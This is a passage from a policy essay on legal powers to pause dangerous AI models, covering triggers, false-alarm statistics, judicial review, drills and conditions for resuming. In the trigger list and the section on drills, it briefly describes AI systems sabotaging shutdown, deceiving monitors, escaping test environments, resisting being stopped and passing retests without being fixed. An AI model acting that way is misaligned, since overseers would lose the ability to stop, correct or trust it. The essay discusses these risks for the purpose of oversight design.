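The same weakness is worse in the Kill Switch Act, because its emergency power begins only when the Secretary finds that an incident "has occurred". Such incidents include unintended behaviour by a model that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage. Others could occur before any such harm, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down or hiding its actions from a monitor. The bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models that cost more than $100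 million in computing power to develop. A CyberScoop article objects that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous a rogue agent is.

Vague triggers have the opposite problem. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that California's announcement doesn't define an emergency. The SAFE AI Act, a congressional outline from November 2026, also doesn't specify what evidence would show a "serious and immediate danger". Whoever held these powers would have to work out what the terms meant during the crisis, under pressure from the developer's lawyers.

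Many current laws also leave it to companies to notice the danger. In the EU, a business that uses a high-risk system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system is dangerous, but the business may have no way of finding out. Developers in California must report a critical safety incident, and within 24 hours if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone. New York has passed a similar law. Perez notes that neither law specifies what the agency should do after it receives the report. Among the instruments surveyed, Perez found only two risk-based triggers that did not depend on the company's own judgement, one in Korea and one in Vietnam.

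A good compromise is for the trigger to force a decision instead of a pause. Any of these events could start the clock:

- an agent gets into computers outside its test environment;
- a model disables or deceives its monitoring;
- an outside evaluator finds a dangerous capability that the regulator has listed in advance;
- the developer withholds evidence that the regulator has requested.

The authority would then have, say, 72 hours to order a pause or give written reasons for not ordering one. This keeps the most useful part of prompt corrective action, which lets officials decline to act but makes them put their names to that decision. The last event on the list matters because a developer that controls the evidence could otherwise prevent a trigger by staying silent. Nobody can foresee every danger, so the authority should also be able to act without a trigger if it explains why.

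### What one alarm justifies

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a new model is dangerous. A test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time and gives a false alarm on a safe one 5% of the time. The model fails the test. The chance that it really is dangerous is now

(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.016 / 0.065 ≈ 25%.

Of 1,000 such models, 20 would be dangerous and 980 safe. The test would catch 16 of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 49 of the safe ones, so only 16 of the 65 flagged models would be dangerous.

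If a dangerous model would do harm of 100 and a pause would avert it, pausing this model prevents expected harm of about 25. That justifies a two-week halt that costs 10, but not a year-long halt that costs 90. (The longer halt lasts 26 times as long but costs only nine times as much because customers find substitutes.) An official who asks only whether the model is dangerous will miss this difference, because the evidence of danger is the same for both orders.

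The answer also depends on numbers that nobody will know exactly. If the initial chance of danger were below about 0.7%, or if the test gave false alarms 15% of the time instead of 5%, the two-week halt would not be worthwhile either. A developer that wanted to avoid a pause would dispute both estimates, so the regulator should settle them with outside experts before a particular model is at issue.

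About three-quarters of the pauses ordered on this evidence would stop a harmless model, even though ordering them would be right. Newspapers will report each of these false alarms as a blunder, and a regulator that is swayed by the criticism will soon stop using the power. Publishing the expected rate of false alarms beforehand would help a little.

The pause also allows time for a second test. If it is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, another positive result raises the chance of danger to 84%, while a negative result cuts it to about 6%. If two weeks turns out to be too short to fix the fault, extending the pause for the rest of the year would cost another 80, which is barely justified at 84% and clearly not at 6%. Two tests built from the same data could easily make the same mistake, though, so a different team should design the second.

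### A court before the order or after it

Requiring court approval before a pause, as Anthropic's draft would, lets a judge block an order from an official with a grudge against the company. American judges can issue temporary orders within hours, sometimes after hearing only one side. But the break-in at Hugging Face lasted three days, so if the government had needed one day to prepare its case and another to argue it, most of the attack would have been over.

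The standard of proof may matter more than the timing. Civil courts often require that a claim be more likely than not, or above 50%. In the example, the chance is only 25% after one positive test, so the regulator would lose, even though a two-week pause would prevent two and a half times as much harm as it caused. "Imminent catastrophic risk" could be even harder to prove. A judge should therefore consider whether the evidence justifies a pause of this length and breadth. The regulator should need stronger evidence for a longer pause, and in the example a second positive test would meet the ordinary civil standard.

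The Kill Switch Act relies on review after an order is issued. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court. The government and Anthropic settled the Fable dispute in 19 days, so a company could suffer most of the harm from an order before any judge reviewed the case.

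An order that takes effect at once, followed by an automatic hearing within about a week, would avoid the worst problems of both approaches. The judge would need access to secret evidence and a technical adviser who works for neither side. Title II's 24-hour limit is too short, because assessing what a model can do takes longer than checking whether a bank is running out of money.

Review should also cover the question on which the company and the government disagree. An older American bill on shutting down parts of the internet would have prevented judges from reviewing what counted as critical infrastructure. TechFreedom's *internet kill switch bill will return* quotes Berin Szoka, who argued that no tighter definition "will prevent abuse without meaningful judicial review".

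### A time limit, and a default when nobody decides

Perez proposes that an emergency order should expire after a short period set by law unless the authority shows again that the order is necessary. Neither Article 93 nor the Kill Switch Act has such a limit. In the example, two weeks would be about right, since that is long enough to run a second test and the losses would be small enough for the first test's result to justify.

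Expiry protects the developer from an official who forgets about the order or prefers not to admit a mistake. But it also lets a nervous official end a justified pause by doing nothing, and a developer can refuse to cooperate until the order expires. The time limit should not run while the developer is withholding evidence, and the authority should have to publish its reasons for letting an order lapse, as it would for renewing one.

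Lawmakers also choose what happens when nobody decides, though they rarely treat it as a choice. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. People walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. An AI regulator will have much better excuses for waiting than those passersby, who all had the authority to stop the escalator and needed no expertise to decide.

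In all five texts in the table, inaction leaves the model running or available. OpenAI would make this explicit by letting the developer release the model without penalty if the government's evaluators miss their deadline because they lack staff or equipment. A deadline is fair to the developer, but under this version Congress could weaken the evaluations by cutting the agency's budget. An alternative is to give the evaluators one short extension when early results are worrying.

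The law could also start a two-week halt to the affected activity automatically if, within 72 hours of a trigger, the authority has neither ordered a pause nor explained its refusal. If all 65 alarms in the example led to automatic two-week halts, the halts would cost 650 and prevent harm of 1,600. Year-long halts would cost 5,850 and prevent the same harm, so only a short, narrow pause should start this way. Essential services would need to be able to switch to their fallbacks before the halt began.

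Some researchers would go further and build the default into the chips, which would stop working unless somebody periodically renewed their authorisation. Perez regards this as a partial answer to the problem of companies judging their own risks, but notes that it depends on who decides whether to renew and on what evidence. It would also make abuse easier, because a government could stop a company by not renewing its licence, without signing an order that a court could examine.

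### The case against an easily used power

Making it easier to order a pause for good reasons also makes it easier to order one for bad reasons. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the US government's power to punish AI companies already has few clear limits and puts protected speech at risk. Klaassen and Frazier add that lawmakers have not made clear when using a kill switch would be justified.

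Political punishment is a real risk. When the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic in 2026, it used a procurement law that officials had previously reserved for foreign adversaries such as Huawei. TechRound reports that a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. The government ordered the June halt of Fable after that dispute. Small Wars Journal (2026), summarising an argument by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, describes the halt as the kind of abuse that Dario Amodei had warned about days earlier, while arguing that the government should have the power to block models. Amazon's finding gave officials a real reason to act, but they kept the order secret, so outsiders had no good way to tell whether it was a safety measure or a reprisal.

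The problem is worse because chatbots answer questions about politics, and an official who disliked the answers could call them a danger to the public. According to Perez's survey, the Chinese rules that let regulators suspend an AI service exist mainly to control information, so this risk, too, is realistic. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the US First Amendment may protect a model's algorithms or outputs to some degree but does not rule out regulation. An order to stop agents from breaking into computers would presumably be much easier to defend than one about what a model says.

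Making the pause power easier to use also makes the threat of using it more effective, even without an order. If companies believe that the White House will shut down a product that annoys it, a phone call may be enough to get them to change the product, and no judge will ever review the case.

A regulator can also pause the wrong model by mistake. In the example, the regulator follows the evidence correctly and still stops three harmless models for each dangerous one. Real tests may be less accurate, and the customers who suffer will have done nothing wrong. CyberScoop's critic adds that compulsory shutdown controls could create new weaknesses and would confirm European fears that Washington can switch off American technology at will.

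These reasons support limiting the power more than they support refusing to create it. Officials could already hurt Anthropic in 2026 by using laws that Congress had written for other purposes, without safeguards designed for AI. Refusing to pass a pause law would leave those powers in place. A pause law reduces abuse only if it also replaces them, so it should forbid the government from using export controls or procurement rules to get around its limits.

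The safeguards differ a lot in how much they would obstruct a justified pause:

| Safeguard | Abuse or error it limits | Does it make a justified pause harder? |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on orders based on a model's political content or its maker's views | Censorship and retaliation | Hardly at all |
| A public log of informal requests to developers | Threats that never reach a court | Slightly, because officials will be more careful about quiet warnings |
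| Published reasons, with secret details for the judge | Invented emergencies | Slightly, because someone must write them quickly |
| Automatic court hearing within a week | Orders without evidence | Somewhat, because officials fear losing in public |
| Expiry after two weeks | Pauses that outlast their reason | Somewhat, because officials must defend the order again |
| Majority vote of an independent board to extend | One official's grudge or mistake | Somewhat, and a timid board could block it |
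| Court approval before any order | Almost any abuse that a judge can recognise | A lot when harm is spreading by the hour |
| Unanimous approval by several bodies | One body's grudge or mistake | A lot, because any of them can refuse |
| Proof that harm is more likely than not | False alarms | A lot, because early evidence will rarely be that strong |

Together, the first six answer most of the objection that the power could be abused, and they would still let an official stop a dangerous model immediately. They cannot prevent a determined government from harming a company for a week or two, and that harm would matter even if a court later overturned the order. The last three would prevent more of it, but they make most sense for restructuring and for long or broad pauses, which leave time for a proper hearing. If a country distrusts its government enough to require the last three for every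 pause, it should probably accept that its regulator will seldom stop anything in time.

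## Practise the pause, test it and plan its end

Even a regulator with well-designed powers will probably hesitate the first time it needs to use them, and developers will expect it to. Zhang argues that officials were too scared to use their new resolution powers in 2023, and thinks they can make those powers credible only by using them competently and repeatedly, starting with less frightening cases.

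### Practise where less is at stake

Zhang wants Congress to lower the main US threshold for resolution plans from $250 billion in assets to perhaps $25 billion, and thinks the right figure is between $10 billion and $50 billion. A $25 billion threshold would cover at least 85 bank holding companies, compared with 34 at $100 billion.

That range has a lower limit because closing a small bank wouldn't show investors how officials would treat a very large one. Since 2010, 373 banks with less than $10 billion in assets have failed. None received special treatment, and nobody feared that the damage would spread. If the threshold is too high, officials will be as frightened as they are now and will rarely get a chance to practise.

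Zhang's evidence that practice helps comes from the Federal Reserve. During the 2008 crisis, the Fed set up six emergency lending programmes in nine months and had to design many of them from scratch. In the 2020 pandemic, it built on those designs and launched 13 programmes in two months. By then investors trusted it enough that some markets calmed as soon as it announced it would lend.

This is good evidence that practice makes officials faster, but weaker evidence that it makes them braver, because emergency lending gives people money while resolution takes it away. The Federal Reserve also learned by lending enormous sums during a disaster rather than by starting small.

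Title II also requires officials to find that a company's failure would seriously harm US financial stability, which they could hardly claim of most $25 billion companies. Congress would have to relax both that test and the threshold, and Zhang concedes that it probably won't even lower the threshold.

### Shrink the halt instead of the company

An AI regulator has few companies to practise on, and the most dangerous are among the largest. Pausing a start-up with a weak model, like closing a small bank, would be easy, but it would be unfair to the start-up and wouldn't show how the regulator would treat OpenAI. The regulator therefore has to practise on the big developers, with short or partial halts.

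Zhang's reasoning about size still applies. A halt that only a few researchers notice proves little, and no official will cut off hospitals for a week as an exercise. A useful exercise falls between the two, where customers notice it briefly or the developer gives up something it values.

Developers have already had some practice. OpenAI stopped some training after the Hugging Face break-in, and on November 30 Anthropic announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Dario Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Engineers learn from these halts how to stop and restart their work, but the halts don't show that a regulator would order one or that a developer would obey an order it disagreed with.

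The law should require the same exercises from every developer above a certain size, and the regulator could draw lots to decide who goes first. Otherwise, the regulator might choose to practise on a company it disliked.

### Drills

In a drill, officials, developers and customers act out a pause without stopping anything. The regulator's duty officer might receive, without warning, a report that resembles the alert OpenAI's staff dismissed on June 27. Officials would assess the evidence, draft an order, get it signed while the head of the agency was on a plane, and reach the people at the cloud companies who would carry it out. An observer would record how long each step took and how many phone numbers worked.

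A drill would reveal missing staff, muddled responsibilities and badly drafted orders. It would reveal much less about whether people would have the courage to order a real pause, because nobody in a drill loses money or faces political pressure. It also wouldn't show that a system would stop when told to. Among 1,213 incidents, Perez found only two in which a system resisted being stopped. A Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and in 2025 the Grok chatbot kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Engineers should therefore also practise in a sealed test environment with agents instructed to evade shutdown.

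A drill is useful only if somebody fixes the faults it exposes. In 2016 the British government rehearsed for an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which showed that the country was not ready for a severe one. When Covid arrived in 2020, the government had still not acted on many of the lessons. An AI regulator should publish each fault it can safely disclose, with a deadline for fixing it.

### Brief live switches

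A live switch moves real customers to their fallback model for about an hour and then moves them back. Other industries already run similar tests. American hospitals run their emergency generators under load for at least half an hour every month. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down some of its own servers at random during working hours, which gives engineers a strong reason to design services that keep running when servers fail.

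A live switch would show whether the fallback can do the customer's actual work and how long it takes to start. The hospital group in the earlier example can manage by hand for two days, after which it loses $1 million a day. If its fallback takes ten days to start instead of the promised three, a long pause would cost it $8 million instead of $1 million, so it would be much better to discover the delay beforehand.

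A few successful tests are weaker evidence than they seem. A fallback that fails 22% of the time would still get through 12 monthly tests without a failure about once in 20 tries, since

0.78¹² ≈ 5%.

Ruling out a 5% failure rate with the same confidence would take about 60 tests without a failure. Customers who use the same fallback could combine their results, though they would all miss a fault that appears only under heavy load.

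Short tests also miss problems that develop slowly, such as a growing backlog of patient notes or small errors that nobody notices for days. Switching one hospital at a time doesn't show whether the substitute supplier could serve them all at once. The regulator would occasionally need to run a longer test and a joint one, the latter perhaps on a quiet Sunday night.

Live tests can do damage. The 1986 Chernobyl accident began during a test of the plant's backup power. Customers should start with unimportant work, keep the original model ready, and be able to call off the test without asking permission. Such a test wouldn't show whether officials would keep the fallback in place for a month while customers complained.

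### Scheduled pauses

The third kind of practice is a pause that begins automatically. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Under this limit, a developer that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve its successors, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

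Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic is experimenting with a shorter pause. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström is unimpressed by the 14-day waits. If six more generations of models remain before humans lose control, as he supposes, the waits would gain 84 days in total. He thinks a company that believes it might destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

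In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates the delays with a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figures are medians of very wide ranges.

| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | About 2 months | About 3½ to 5 months |
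| 14 days' wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By comparison, delaying a training run by six weeks while research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low. Lifland wants a much longer slowdown but sees the 14-day wait as a chance to practise the technique.

Practising with a waiting period would show whether a developer can keep a finished model away from its own researchers. This is harder than it sounds, because the same engineers may use the model to fix a customer's bug in the morning and to improve a training program in the afternoon. The wait would also give outside evaluators something definite to check. Anthropic has argued that a pause would hold only if the leading developers joined in and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could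 soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. A two-week wait would test, with little disruption, whether any developer can show this.

A waiting period wouldn't test the customers' fallbacks, since the developer could sell the new model in the meantime. It also wouldn't test an emergency order, because the developer would know the dates and could give its researchers other work. Anthropic could also abandon a voluntary wait, as it abandoned its promise to pause.

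The agency's power to extend the wait may be the most useful part for a nervous regulator. If five developers each trained three such models a year, the agency would make 15 decisions a year on whether to extend it. Adding ten days so an evaluator can finish a test is a small decision with a visible downside, much like resolving one of Zhang's $25 billion banks. Officials who had done it several times and defended it to an angry company would be better prepared to order a longer pause.

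The rule would need careful drafting. A developer could evade it by improving its models in many small steps, none of which counts as "significantly greater capabilities", and Lifland's estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait covers every step. David Sacks objects that Amodei's wider plan is "regulatory capture", because big companies can afford its fixed costs and small ones can't. His objection is stronger against compulsory audits than against a wait that applies only to frontier models. VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *AI leaders beg* that 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws.

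### Why a way back makes a halt easier to order

Officials may also hesitate because they don't know how a pause would end. In the earlier example of a model that failed one test, a pause prevented expected harm of 25, a two-week halt cost 10, and a year-long halt cost 90. If q is the chance that a two-week halt drags on for a year, the expected cost is

10 + 80q,

which is less than 25 only if q is below about 19%. Without agreed conditions for lifting the order, an official might put q at 30%, expect a cost of 34, and leave the model running. If agreed conditions reduced q to 5%, the expected cost would be 14, and the pause would be clearly worthwhile.

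Aviation has a well-developed process for returning grounded aircraft to service. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft on March 13, 2019, and lifted the order 20 months later. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists what happened in between.

Investigators first identified seven safety issues that had contributed to the crashes. Boeing redesigned the flight-control software to use two computers at once and, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, also had to reroute some of the wiring.

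The FAA then tested how the new software handled failures, audited the way Boeing had written it, and watched crews from four airlines work with it. Regulators from the US, Brazil, Canada and Europe had pilots from around the world try out the proposed training. Experts who had played no part in the original approval reviewed the repairs. In September 2020 the head of the FAA, Steve Dickson, took the new training and flew the plane for two hours.

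After the FAA lifted the grounding order, airlines still had to modify each plane, train their pilots, test a sensor and make a readiness flight before the planes could return to service. The FAA kept the job of inspecting every new plane built during the grounding. For planes already in the American fleet, the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) took effect only once the agency had published the directive requiring the repairs. Other countries made their own decisions, and EASA, the European regulator, set out its conditions in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* in January 2021.

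The outside checks mattered because the first approval had gone badly wrong. An international panel found that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some employees who had authority to approve designs for the FAA, and that the FAA had assigned too few specialists (Insurance Journal, 2019). An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it let a developer judge its own repairs.

It is less clear that this process made the FAA quicker to act in 2019. China grounded the plane two days before the FAA did, other countries followed China, and Boeing's chief executive assured President Trump by telephone that the plane was safe. Nobody had a repair yet. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded planes with the same kind of panel the next day. That order let each plane fly again once its operator had inspected it and fixed any faults by an approved method, and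 the grounding lasted about three weeks. Knowing how the grounding would end probably helped the FAA act quickly, but the 2024 order was also much narrower, and the FAA had its experience of 2019 to draw on.

### Conditions for lifting an AI pause

None of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed fully explains when a halted system may resume. Fable returned in stages, but the government and Anthropic worked out those stages as they went.

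An emergency order that lasts two weeks can simply expire. Any extension should state:

1. the fault or danger that justifies it;
2. what the developer must repair, and which test would show that the repair works;
3. who will run the test, which should not be the people who approved the model the first time;
4. which customers and uses will return first, and what the developer must monitor afterwards;
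5. what happens if no repair works by a given date, such as permanent withdrawal of the model.

Repairs to an AI model will be harder to validate than Boeing's repairs to the 737 MAX. Engineers could trace the plane's behaviour to particular software and wires, but developers often can't say why a model misbehaves. Training the model until it passes the test it failed may only teach it to behave well on that test, so evaluators should keep some tests secret from the developer. Returning the model to service in stages also helps, since a fault that survives will affect fewer people before somebody notices.

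The regulator should be able to add a condition if it discovers a second fault, but it should have to publish the evidence. Otherwise, an official who wanted to keep a company shut could go on inventing conditions, and having a list of conditions for reopening would reassure nobody.

### Signs that the power is losing credibility

A regulator can lose credibility long before it refuses to order a justified pause, so an outside auditor should look for warning signs every year.

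One warning sign is that reviewers never reject a plan. American regulators jointly rejected five of the largest banks' plans in 2016 but found no shortcomings in any of 64 plans in May 2026. If reviewers had an independent 5% chance of finding a shortcoming in each plan, they would find none in 64 plans only about 4% of the time. The plans may have become very good, or the reviewers less strict. Zhang suspects that after about ten years, banks find it easy to revise the previous plan and file it again. An auditor could test reviewers by planting known faults in copies of the plans, such as two hospitals relying on the same spare computers, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

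Insurance prices can show whether outsiders expect the regulator to act. Suppose experts put the chance that the conditions for a pause will arise next year at 10%, and an insurer sells a hospital a policy that pays $17 million if a pause happens. An insurer that expected the regulator always to act would charge about $1.7 million, plus its costs and profit. If it charges $340,000, it is behaving as though the chance of a pause were at most 2%, which implies that it expects the regulator to act no more than one time in five when the conditions arise.

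The interest rates lenders charge are harder to interpret. Cheap loans to a dangerous developer could mean that lenders expect a rescue, expect no pause, or expect a good pause plan to protect them. The share price helps to separate these explanations. When an evaluator announces a finding that should lead to a pause, shareholders should expect losses even if the plan is excellent. If the shares barely move, investors probably don't expect a pause. If the shares fall sharply but the riskiest bonds don't, lenders may be counting on a rescue.

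| Warning sign | What to measure | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers never reject a plan | The share rejected each year, and the share of planted faults that reviewers catch | Developers have fixed their plans |
| Officials keep extending deadlines | The number of extensions and total days overdue for each plan, repair and decision | The first deadlines were unrealistic |
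| New contracts penalise a pause | The share of new contracts, by value, that end, demand early repayment or charge a fee after a pause order, and the total due within 30 days of one | Similar clauses are normal in other industries |
| Lenders price in a rescue | The extra interest on the developer's bonds compared with equally risky companies, and how bonds and shares react to bad safety news | The pause plan protects lenders, or investors already knew the news |
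| Faults found in drills stay unfixed | The share still open after six months, and how many appear again in the next drill | The repair needs new equipment that the developer has already ordered |
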